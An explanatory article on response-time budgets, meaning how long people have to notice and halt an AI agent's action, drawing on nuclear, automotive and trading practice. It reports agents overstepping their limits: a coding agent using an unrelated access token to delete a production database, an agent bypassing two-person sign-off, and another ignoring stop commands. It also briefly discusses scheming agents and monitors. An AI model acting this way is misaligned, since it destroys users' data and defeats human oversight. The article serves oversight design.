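# Response-time budgets for human review and halting of AI actions

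## What a response-time budget is

A response-time budget states how long people have to notice, judge and stop an AI system's action in time to prevent harm. It divides that time among the steps from the start of the harmful action to the moment the halt takes effect, so that a designer can check in advance whether a person could intervene in time. The practice predates today's AI; nuclear regulators, for instance, expect plant owners to show that operators can finish a safety action in the time available during an accident. AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking many actions of their own in other software, raise the same problem, often at much higher speed.

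On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential error. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command erased the database and its backups in 9 seconds, with no confirmation step.

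If Railway had sent an alert the instant the command arrived, someone at PocketOS would have had nine seconds to pick up a phone, read the message, work out that the storage held live customer data, and cancel. The deletion would have finished before most people had read the whole alert. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes that Friday afternoon, but ten minutes is more than sixty times as long as the deletion took.

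In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion. The agent's command went through an older API, which deleted the data immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the 48-hour window to that API. The same command therefore left people either nine seconds or two days to respond, depending on the interface used rather than on how fast they could react.

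Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, using a much larger set of cases. They coded 695 documented incidents and concluded that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation deploys the agent as well as on the underlying model. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent had high autonomy in 54 of those 60, compared with only about a third of all the incidents. The counts cover only incidents that reached public databases, and the researchers draw no conclusion from them about how often such failures happen.

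Anyone who sets a response-time budget for an AI system has to decide how much time to give people, and whether an automated monitor (software, often itself an AI model, that examines another system's actions) may count toward that time, since a monitor can respond in seconds while a person needs minutes. They can learn from nuclear power, aviation, driving automation and process plants, where people have been making the same decision for decades, sometimes badly.

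### From the first action to the halt

Researchers divide the human part of the response in similar ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. A budget needs to cover these steps and the machine delays before and after them, such as the time a log takes to update and the time the system takes to stop after somebody presses the button.

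The full chain begins when the harmful action starts. Some time later a sign of it appears, meaning anything a monitor or a person could in principle detect. This delay alone can make it too late to prevent the harm. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records, where the log entry appeared only after the data had left. Once there is a sign, software sends an alert and a person has to notice it. The person then has to work out what the action is, what it affects, and whether it is wrong at all. The recognition time is the time spent noticing and understanding the alert.

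The decision comes next, and it can take longer than it should if nobody knows who has the authority to make it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk systems but does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. The reaction time runs from recognition to the start of the corrective action. Then the person carries that action out, and finally the stop takes effect or fails to. Wang and colleagues report that a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software begin mass-deleting her email. She recognised the problem and decided correctly, but the stop commands she repeatedly sent from her phone had no effect, and more than 200 messages were permanently lost by the time she reached her computer and killed the process.

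The basic condition is short. The time available must exceed the time required, with something to spare:

$$T_{\text{required}} = t_{\text{sign}} + t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{stop}}$$

$$\text{margin} = T_{\text{available}} - T_{\text{required}} \geq m$$

Here the time available runs from the start of the action to the point of no return, after which stopping no longer prevents the harm. The smallest margin the designer will accept is *m*. The inequality comes almost directly from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016), whose guidance on manual operator actions requires an analysis showing that the time available is greater than the time required. The Commission also wants the margin to cover the uncertainty in the estimates. One method it accepts is to set the margin to the longest time needed to recover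 from any single credible operator error.

The time available and the time required should be measured from the same starting point, whether that is the start of the trouble or the alert. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to fires at nuclear plants, the available time begins when operators receive a cue, not when the trouble begins. If a designer measures the time available from the start of the action but the time required from the alert, the comparison leaves out the delay before the alert, which is the slowest part of some chains.

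In a hypothetical case, an AI agent in an accounts department submits a batch of supplier payments with the wrong bank details, and the bank releases the batch ten minutes later. The time available to review and halt the batch is 600 seconds.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | The batch shows up in the payment log | 30 |
| Alert goes out | Monitoring software spots the changed details and messages a clerk | 15 |
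| Person notices | The clerk finishes a phone call and looks at the screen | 120 |
| Person understands | The clerk compares the account numbers with last month's | 150 |
| Person decides | The clerk concludes that the batch must not go out | 45 |
| Person acts | The clerk finds the cancel control and uses it | 20 |
| Stop takes effect | The bank's system withdraws the batch | 10 |
| **Time required** | | **390** |

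The margin is 210 seconds. If the worst credible mistake is that the clerk opens the wrong supplier's record and has to repeat the comparison, that adds 150 seconds, and the halt still arrives with a minute to spare. But if the clerk takes six minutes to notice the alert instead of two, the total is 630 seconds and the money leaves half a minute before the cancellation. The designer would have to measure how long clerks take to notice alerts to find out whether a six-minute delay is credible.

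The clerk's own steps take 335 of the 390 seconds. Better monitoring software could save at most 45 seconds and a faster cancel function at most 10, so any large gain has to come from giving the clerk less to work out or making the bank wait longer. The clerk could not stop a nine-second deletion even if every machine step took no time.

### What "time" means before, during and after an action

In the payment example, a person must act before the system does, but many arrangements for human oversight don't work this way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. At a gate, the system produces no decision without a person's contribution, while a person at a switch can redirect a process that would otherwise continue.

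When an action requires prior approval, the system waits until a person agrees, so a slow reviewer causes delay but usually no harm. For many irreversible actions, this is the best option available. But sometimes the delay itself does damage, as when an agent defends a network against an intruder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) expresses this as a ratio, the decision window divided by the time a competent person needs to review. If the intruder will get through in two minutes and a reviewer needs five, the ratio is 0.4, and a person cannot review each action in time.

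Waiting also costs money, which gives organisations a motive to ask for fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the held action and letting the agent continue with the rest. An approval gate gives reviewers time only if the agent cannot bypass it. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

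In supervision during action, a person watches the system act and can stop it. The chain of steps above must finish before the harm occurs. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes a test that deserves wide use. It compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the delays of the alert and the stop, under a realistic workload with several agents running at once. The shortest time matters because a designer can learn little from the average case about the case that does the damage. Some actions are over too quickly for anyone to correct. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, although people can still set its trigger distances beforehand.

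A hold is a deliberate delay during which someone can cancel an action. It gives people more time to intervene, but the action doesn't need their approval. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion is a hold. If nobody objects, the deletion goes through, whereas under an approval rule the data would be kept if nobody responded. The difference is easy to miss on a screen that shows a countdown and two buttons.

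Review after action means that a person examines what the system did once it has finished. The response time then includes the delay before anyone discovers a problem, which can be very long. Raftari recounts an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of an Anthropic model reached real outside systems during a security test. The company's first review missed it, and Anthropic disclosed it only in September. Stopping a system at that point cannot undo the original action, but the delay still matters because more harm can build up in the meantime. An agent that issues the same wrong refund forty times an hour will issue 960 between daily reviews.

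Baum and Laux distinguish the forms by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, not by how many hours pass. A clerk who checks a day's decisions in the evening is doing preventive work if the letters go out the next morning, but only reviewing after the fact if they went out at noon. One agent may also need all three forms for different actions, so a single budget for the whole agent will usually be wrong for most of what it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point". That is a good aim, but a stop control that worked throughout those nine seconds would not have helped PocketOS, because nobody could have used it in time.

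### Safety cases, certification and credit

The older industries put their time budgets inside a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers then try to find flaws in its claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a good example for AI. The claim is that the developer will take down a coding agent once it has confirmed that the agent is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing aims of its own. The objection is that detection and take-down are slow, and the agent's code may already have reached a product by then. The answer is to make every piece of code pass a review before anyone can deploy it, so the developer no longer has to catch the agent before its code is deployed. For problems that surface later, the developer traces and removes everything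 the agent has contributed since its last clean state. I would count that second part as damage control, since it helps only if the code has not yet done anything irreversible.

Certification is an official finding that a design meets set requirements, generally before anyone may use or sell it. An applicant who wants the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to certify a reactor design includes the analysis of time available and time required in the application. Conformity assessments under the EU's AI Act similarly check a product against the Act's requirements before it enters the market. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that this approach suits agents well, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They also note that the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending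 on the type of system.

Credit is permission to assume, in a safety case, that a person or device will do its part. If the case says "an operator closes the valve within twenty minutes" and the regulator accepts this, the operator has credit for closing the valve, and the designer may leave out a mechanism that would have closed it automatically. According to an abstract in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets time requirements that operator actions must meet "to receive credit in the safety analysis" and helps designers determine which actions have to be automatic. According to the text of another edition in the same catalogue, the standard's intervals are minimum times that the plant's design must provide, not predictions of how fast operators will work.

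A human action needs more than one successful demonstration to earn credit. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fire guide calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. Similarly, a reviewer who once caught a runaway agent has shown only that catching one is possible. If operators still cannot act in time after the applicant has changed the design, the Commission advises the applicant to consider automating the action.

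## Working out how long there is before harm is done

The time available differs from one action to the next, so a designer has to work it out for each action the system can take. There are four steps:

1. List the actions, including those the system could take with credentials nobody meant it to have.
2. Find the point of no return for each one.
3. Measure the shortest time in which the system can reach that point under real load.
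4. Put that time in the budget, not the average.

### Listing actions and finding the point of no return

The list should start from what the system's permissions allow. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a test environment, but Abdelwahab writes that the access token it found carried the widest access Railway offers. A list based on the agent's task would have left out the deletion of the live database.

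Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* roughly sorts actions by whether they can be undone. It counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a test environment as reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer, five-level scale to rate 536 tools, the functions that agents call to act on other software. The lowest level covers calls that only read data. The highest contains about a fifth of the tools, including any that deliver content to outsiders.

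They set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. If restoration would cure the harm, the point of no return comes as soon as any of these conditions fails, for example when a backup expires or a customer opens an email.

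The ratings depend partly on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI assistant's help, 75 ratings matched the draft list and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, so a designer should record those assumptions beside each action.

It can also be hard to tell which step commits the action. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a phone agent that a user has authorised to transfer money. The agent selects the wrong recipient at step 6, then presses "Send" at step 8 and "Confirm" at step 9. Here only "Confirm" moves the money, but in another app "Send" might do so. If the designer can't find out which button moves the money, the budget should end at the earlier one.

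An agent may also break a rule and do irreversible harm at different times. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in an agent's run: the first at which the risk is visible, the one that violates the policy, and the last at which stopping still prevents the harm. An agent violates the policy as soon as it copies customer files into a shared folder, but if the folder isn't published until midnight, the files can still be removed before then.

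One action can have several points of no return, because it can do several kinds of harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but nobody could undo the outage. Whoever sets a response-time budget therefore has to specify which harm it is meant to prevent.

### Measuring the shortest time

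A system fails Raftari's test if harm can occur before the alert and the stop have taken effect. Such a system must pause the action before it happens, because monitoring it afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. Raftari counts the reviewer's decision time as a delay but leaves it out of the comparison. A response-time budget must include it, because it is often the longest delay.

The test has been proposed but has no results yet. Raftari describes how to run such trials. The agents work among simulated company services and decoy websites, and cannot reach real outside systems. Testers repeat each task with new random settings and fresh credentials, and record the time until a harmful effect occurs and the time from an alert to an effective stop.

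Suppose a company tests an agent that clears old files out of cloud storage. The first sign of trouble is that the agent opens a credential unrelated to its task, and the point of no return is the moment the storage service accepts a delete command. In 20 runs that go wrong, the agent takes 40 steps on average to get from one to the other, but only 4 in the fastest run. *Safety Sentry* (2026), which tests software that checks each of an agent's actions, reports a pace of 3.75 seconds a step for an agent built on GPT-5.5. If people need 90 seconds from the first sign to a completed halt, the two figures lead to opposite conclusions:

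| | Average run | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from first sign to deletion | 40 | 4 |
| Time available | 150 s | 15 s |
| Time required | 90 s | 90 s |
| **Margin** | **60 s** | **−75 s** |

Even the fastest test run probably gives too optimistic an estimate of the time before harm. If later runs resemble the tests, the chance that at least one of the next *m* runs is faster than all *n* test runs is *m*/(*n* + *m*). After 20 tests, that chance is about 5% for the next run and 98% for the next thousand.

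For severe harm, it is safer to work out the fewest steps the action could take. An agent that already holds the credential needs one command, which takes less than four seconds at the pace above. No person can supervise that, so the designer has to change how the deletion works. For an error that costs a few dollars to correct, the fastest observed run with a reasonable margin is usually enough.

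The tests also need a realistic number of agents, because many agents running at once can slow the monitor and lengthen the queue for reviewers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. A trial with one agent and a waiting reviewer would be a poor way to estimate the time available there.

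### Process safety time and the fault-tolerant time interval

Chemical plant designers call the equivalent quantity the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, uses the definition in the international standard IEC 61508: the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes another part of the same standard, in which the period ends when the protective action must be complete. The second definition is better for a budget because once a chemical reaction can sustain itself, closing the feed valve may no longer help, even if the vessel hasn't burst yet.

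The start of the period also causes trouble, as Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee for the related standard IEC 61511, explains in a 2025 episode of the Kenexis podcast. In his example, the process safety time starts when a pump that cools a reactor fails. But the coolant keeps flowing for a while, the reactor takes time to heat up, and the heat takes time to reach the sensor. Minutes may pass before the temperature reaches the level that triggers the safety system, which then has only the remaining time to act.

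The committee therefore plans to add a "maximum equipment response time", which starts only when the safety system has something to react to. Marszal expects the old term to survive because so many people use it. He also wants each component to have its own limit, for example one second for the sensor, one for the controller and eight for the valve, because the valve's supplier can do little with a total. The team that maintains an AI system's stop function needs its own limit for the same reason.

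Car engineers use the fault-tolerant time interval, which a Texas Instruments chip safety manual describes as similar to process safety time. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) cites the car safety standard ISO 26262, which defines the interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. To measure the interval, engineers deliberately introduce a fault, time how long the danger takes to develop, and keep the shortest result for each hazard.

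Testers know exactly when the fault began, but when the hazardous event begins has been a matter of opinion. Jones and colleagues propose a danger score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and road conditions, with an agreed threshold for each kind of hazard. People still choose the threshold, but they do so before seeing the test results. An AI developer could likewise decide in advance whether a leak begins when a file leaves the network or when somebody opens it.

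### Harm that accumulates

A deletion or a payment does its harm at one moment, and a halt either arrives before that moment or doesn't. Messages and trades are different, because each may do only a little harm but the system keeps producing them. A late halt still prevents the rest. The harm already done when it arrives is roughly

$$\text{exposure} = \text{rate} \times \text{response time}$$

where the response time runs from the first harmful action to the moment the halt takes effect. The designer can turn this round by choosing the largest acceptable exposure and dividing it by the rate. The result is the time available.

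For example, five copies of a customer-service agent might each send 12 messages a minute that misstate a shop's returns policy. That makes 60 wrong messages a minute, so if people need eight minutes to notice and halt the agents, 480 customers will receive one. If the shop can correct at most 100 of these messages by hand, people have 100 seconds to notice and halt the agents. Adding five more copies would cut that to 50 seconds, even though each agent would still send messages at the same rate.

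Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), old code on one of eight servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would still have lost about $50 million if it had halted trading after five minutes.

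The average hides a change in the rate, however. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same fault on them. A budget should therefore use the highest rate the system can reach, including after a mistaken repair.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool also fell behind at high volume and gave inaccurate reports. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that pointed to the error. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them, so the available time went unused.

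### Gaining time with caps, stages and holds

When the time available is too short, the designer can often lengthen it. A rate cap slows the accumulation of harm, and a total cap limits the harm even if nobody responds. In the shop example, a cap of 10 messages a minute across all the agents would reduce the number of customers exposed over eight minutes from 480 to 80. But a legitimate notice to 6,000 customers would then take ten hours instead of 100 minutes. A total cap of 100 messages wouldn't slow the sending rate, but somebody would have to be there to release the next hundred. Either cap must count all the agents together, since five agents with a limit of 100 each can send 500.

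A cap also has to stop the system automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The firm ended with about $6.65 billion in long and short positions combined. If these had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Because the account also held other positions, an automatic limit that tight might have interrupted legitimate trading, but that would have cost far less than the unwanted trades did.

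With staged release, an action reaches a small group first and everyone else later. If the shop sends its notice to 60 customers and waits an hour, a mistake reaches 60 people instead of 6,000. This delays the remaining notices by an hour, and it fails if the first stage doesn't use the faulty part. Knight installed its new code in stages from July 27 but missed one server. The orders that triggered the old code on that server arrived only when a new trading programme opened on August 1, so the earlier stages couldn't expose the mistake.

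A hold is useful only if people learn of the pending action, and the designer must also decide what happens when nobody responds. Railway's hold extends the 15 seconds in the storage example to 48 hours, but it also delays deletions that customers want. In a thread on the company's support forum, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer who wanted to delete a storage volume learned that nobody could shorten the wait.

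A hold works only if it covers every route to the same result. *Postgress volume lost* (2026) records that another Railway customer lost a database volume through the same gap between dashboard and API on April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The designer has to base the response-time budget on the fastest route, which in that case allowed no time at all.

The system must not be able to cancel the hold either. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, but users can empty it immediately. An agent with permission to delete items and empty the trash would leave people no more time to intervene than if there were no trash folder.

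Holds that need a person's answer also use up the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the second can produce worse results because the reviewer starts approving everything. Its evidence comes from modelling, not studies of people. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends requiring approval for high-risk or irreversible actions and letting low-risk, reversible ones proceed without it.

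Software checks can hold an action without a person, but they add little time for a person to step in. *Safety Sentry*'s check takes 1.57 seconds a step. In the storage example, that would lengthen the fastest run from 15 seconds to about 21. This is still more than a minute less than a person needs, so the check helps only if it blocks the deletion itself.

### Making actions recoverable

If a deletion is recoverable, the point of no return comes after it. The designer has to prepare for recovery beforehand, because the deletion may destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes building each tool in three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need (such as a copy of the database), the second carries out the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. This takes storage and time, and it can't reverse some actions, such as external emails and payments.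 When several agents share a system, *CoAgent* makes those actions wait until agents with priority have finished, which loses some of the speed gained by running the agents in parallel.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back actions in only 27 of 435 works.

A saved copy also becomes less useful as other people carry on working. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file undid the agent's edit but erased changes somebody else had made since. Merging the versions preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a decision. A clean recovery may therefore be practical only until a colleague next saves the file, long before the backup expires.

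### Secrets and small steps

None of this helps much once confidential information has been disclosed. Deleting a message doesn't remove what its readers have learned, and a backup restores only the sender's copy. A company can cancel a leaked password, though someone may already have used it, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked medical record. A disclosure can't be undone once the information leaves the system, so any check has to come before then. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes saving a snapshot before every destructive action, recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach outside the system.

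Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable on their own. An agent may read a customer table for a legitimate report and later open a web page whose address contains some of that data. Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of earlier agent runs to test a rule for such cases. Once an agent has read any data, the rule requires approval for every action that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

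In all 29 successful attacks that could be traced to a particular action, the rule would have paused that action. A simpler rule that asked for approval whenever the agent changed something would have paused 18. The 11 extra catches all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The new rule added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs, but the simpler rule already made 1,895. The recordings came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

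Stopping the agent as soon as it reads the customer table would give people more time, but it would also block the legitimate report, as Gu and colleagues point out in a similar example. The designer therefore has to list harmful combinations as well as single actions. In a combination like this, the first clear sign of trouble may be the last step, which leaves no time to respond unless the system waits before carrying it out.

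## How nuclear regulators decide whether operators have enough time

Nuclear regulators use two approaches to decide whether a plant can rely on people to respond in the time available. Britain's regulator starts from a fixed threshold: a plant should be able to protect itself for about the first 30 minutes of an accident. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a plant's owner rely on people to respond in less time if the owner can show, eventually with real crews in a simulator, that they can do the job.

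### The 30-minute rule

The British threshold appears in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The guide applies two design principles. Under ESS.8, safety systems should respond automatically to faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, and should then need no help from people. Under ESS.9, if a safety system will eventually need a person's support, the owner has to demonstrate that the system can run unaided for long enough. A cooling system, for instance, should hold enough water that nobody has to start another supply early in the accident.

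Half an hour is long compared with aviation, where designers have assumed that pilots react within seconds. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a study of how long operators need, which would differ for each fault and each plant. The rule is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, dozens of indications may be changing at once, and they don't yet understand what has happened. Designers must therefore build automatic systems that can cover that period.

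A designer can apply a round number such as 30 minutes before there is a control room, a procedure or a crew to test, and nobody can shorten it with an optimistic estimate of how fast operators are. But the owner still has to work out whether 30 minutes is enough for a particular task.

Suppose the clock starts when operators receive an indication that the plant needs its safety system. Let *D* be a cautious estimate of the minutes they need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, and *E* the minutes they need to carry the response out. Let *L* be the latest minute at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. ONR's timeline then amounts to this test:

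$$\max(30, D) + E < L$$

The safety case can't count on operators to act before minute 30, even if they need only 12 minutes to diagnose the fault. The other 18 minutes are margin. If diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the safety case must allow all 40. The clock doesn't restart when new information comes in, but the owner must still show that operators have enough time for each subsequent task.

Regulators agree more on the 30-minute figure than on when the clock starts. The British principle counts from when the safety system begins to initiate, while the guide's appendix counts from when operators see that the system is needed. The association of Western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that began the accident. ONR points out that these moments are often close together, but if an indication takes four minutes to reach the control room, the European version leaves operators 26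 minutes. The same ambiguity has come up in the United States, where NRC staff (2008) wrote "Less than 30 minutes from what?" beside an industry paper's list of operator actions that regulators had approved at under 30 minutes.

### What operators may do sooner

The rule restricts what a safety case may assume, but operators may still act during the half hour. They may start a safety system before the automatic controls do, and they may step in to restore one that fails to work properly. They should not be able to switch off or weaken a working safety system while the protection signal for it is still active.

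A safety case that depends on early operator action needs a special justification. For new plants, ONR strongly expects designers to follow the rule as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner of an existing plant can ask for an exception but must explain why automation isn't reasonably practicable. The owner must also show that the alarm is unmistakable, that the action is simple, and that operators train for it regularly and can see whether the action worked.

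The clearest exception is a crane driver, who is already at the controls. Few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane, so ONR accepts that an owner might credit the driver with reacting in much less than 30 minutes. For an operator whom the control room sends elsewhere in the plant, the calculation allows at least 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room, then adds the time to pass on the instruction, walk there and do the work.

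The rule also covers only design-basis faults, which the designers have analysed and built the plant to withstand. For more severe accidents, the owner uses realistic estimates instead. Inspectors should still be very cautious about claims that operators can act quickly in these accidents, because operators have experienced them only in exercises and perhaps in simulators that model them imperfectly.

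### From fixed intervals to tracked times

American engineers once had fixed minimum times too, in the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which the American Nuclear Society published in 1984 and revised in 1994. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from the early 1990s, designers applied these simple rules early in a project, and the times included conservative margins.

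The industry paper that the NRC marked up in 2008 describes three intervals that were added together. The first ran from the start of the event to the first indication, and the second ran from that indication to the earliest moment an operator's action could count. The third allowed at least one minute for each "discrete manipulation". Any action needed within 30 minutes also had to be possible from the control room.

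The industry paper argued that the standard never clearly defined a discrete manipulation. It proposed that opening two valves and starting a pump should count as one manipulation if all three controls were on the same touch screen, and as three if the operator had to move between screens. The same job would then take one minute or three, depending on the screen layout. The paper also argued that diagnosis would take no longer than one manipulation when two separate alarms and good training pointed to a single procedure. The NRC's staff didn't find this realistic, because the failure in question would set off a cascade of alarms and slow the operators down.

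The evidence for the fixed intervals was also thin. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered using them in NUREG-1852, its 2007 guide to manual actions after fires, but decided against it. It judged that the relevant data were limited, that the intervals were probably too conservative for most fire actions, and that their technical basis was unclear. Later Commission guidance accepts the standard's way of dividing a task into parts but warns that the times may be wrong for digital controls, because engineers validated them on analogue ones.

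ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) has a different purpose from the 1984 edition, which gave criteria for determining a minimum response time. The current edition gives methods for identifying actions that have a time limit, calculating and validating the times, and tracking and documenting them. Its title no longer includes the word "design", which fits a standard that plant staff can keep using after the design is finished.

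### Demonstrating that people can act in time

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its method in an attachment to *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the manual its staff use to review applications. An applicant may propose another method but must show that it is acceptable. The more urgent the action, the more closely the staff examine it, but no amount of spare time exempts an action from review.

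The analysis begins with separate estimates of the time available and the time required. Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant would behave during the accident. To find the time required, specialists list every step in order, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump, and estimate how long each takes. They may draw on interviews with operators, records of past events, mock-ups of the controls, software models of human behaviour or a panel of experts. The steps can use only equipment that would still work during the accident. The estimate must also assume the smallest crew the plant is allowed to run with, and include the time to call in more people if the job needs them.

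The next step is to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of how much time operators need and how much they have. The NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014), which announced an earlier version of the method, recorded that commenters had wanted more guidance on this uncertainty, and the staff revised the text in response. Under the current version, reviewers look more closely if the gap between the two estimates is less than 30 minutes. Britain also uses a 30-minute figure, but as the earliest point at which a person's action normally counts.

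A second group then checks the estimate in a preliminary validation. Its members must not have done the original analysis, so that they notice its unstated assumptions. The group includes operators, technical experts and human-factors experts. They might talk through the steps at a table, walk through them at a mock-up or try them on a partial simulator. If the margin is under 30 minutes, they must use at least two methods. The NRC recommends this stage for new designs and complex modifications because failing the final test would force a redesign late in the project.

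The final test takes place in real time on a simulator that reproduces the particular plant. All of an existing plant's crews take part, using the written procedures, and anyone who performs a licensed operator's task must hold a current licence for that unit. Every action has to pass two tests:

1. The crews' average time is no longer than the estimated time required.
2. Each crew's own time, plus the margin from the analysis, is less than the time available.

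After approval, the owner doesn't have to repeat the whole simulator test, but must monitor whether operators can still perform the action and protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes. The NRC also expects the plant's designers to be trained on these actions. Otherwise, an engineer who moves a control might add a minute to the response without realising that the minute mattered.

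### Feasible and reliable actions after a fire

The difference between what people can do and what they will do reliably became a practical problem after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of backup safety equipment. The Commission then required plants to separate such cables, for example with a three-hour fire barrier, or with 20 feet of clear space plus detectors and automatic fire suppression. Some plants planned to send an operator to turn a valve or pull a fuse instead. By 2002 this practice was widespread, according to the industry's representative, and the Commission told plants that using it without approval broke the rules.

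Reviewers had to decide when an operator's action could substitute for a fire-resistant wall. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fire guide, the plant owner shows that an action is feasible through a timed demonstration by an established crew chosen at random. The owner may not select the most recently trained people, and may not lay out the tools beforehand.

To call the action reliable, the owner must also allow for what the demonstration leaves out. In a real fire, operators may have to put on breathing apparatus, detour around smoke, or turn a stiff valve wheel, and some crews will be slower than others. If smoke could seriously affect visibility, reviewers generally shouldn't credit the action. An operator who may have to perform the action can't also belong to the brigade fighting that fire.

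People are poor at guessing these times. In one extreme case in the guide, a complex job that was expected to take 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. Even a demonstration can underestimate the time needed. A search had found almost no usable data on this, so the Commission brought together six experts in 2004 to estimate how much extra time a real fire would need.

### One action under both approaches

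In the panel's first case, a fire could open relief valves and let coolant escape from the reactor, so an operator has to pull the fuses that power the valves. Detecting and locating the fire takes 5 minutes. Briefing the operator, walking to the cabinet, pulling the fuses and reporting back take one minute each. The action is clearly feasible because it requires 9 minutes in total and about 20 are available.

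Each expert privately estimated how many minutes a real fire might add, and the estimates ranged from 1 to 30. After they discussed their reasons and estimated again, the range was 9 to 18, with three of the six choosing 10. The panel was converging on a factor of about two, which would turn 9 minutes into 18 and leave 2 to spare. But two of the six revised estimates (12 and 18 extra minutes) would have taken the total past 20 minutes.

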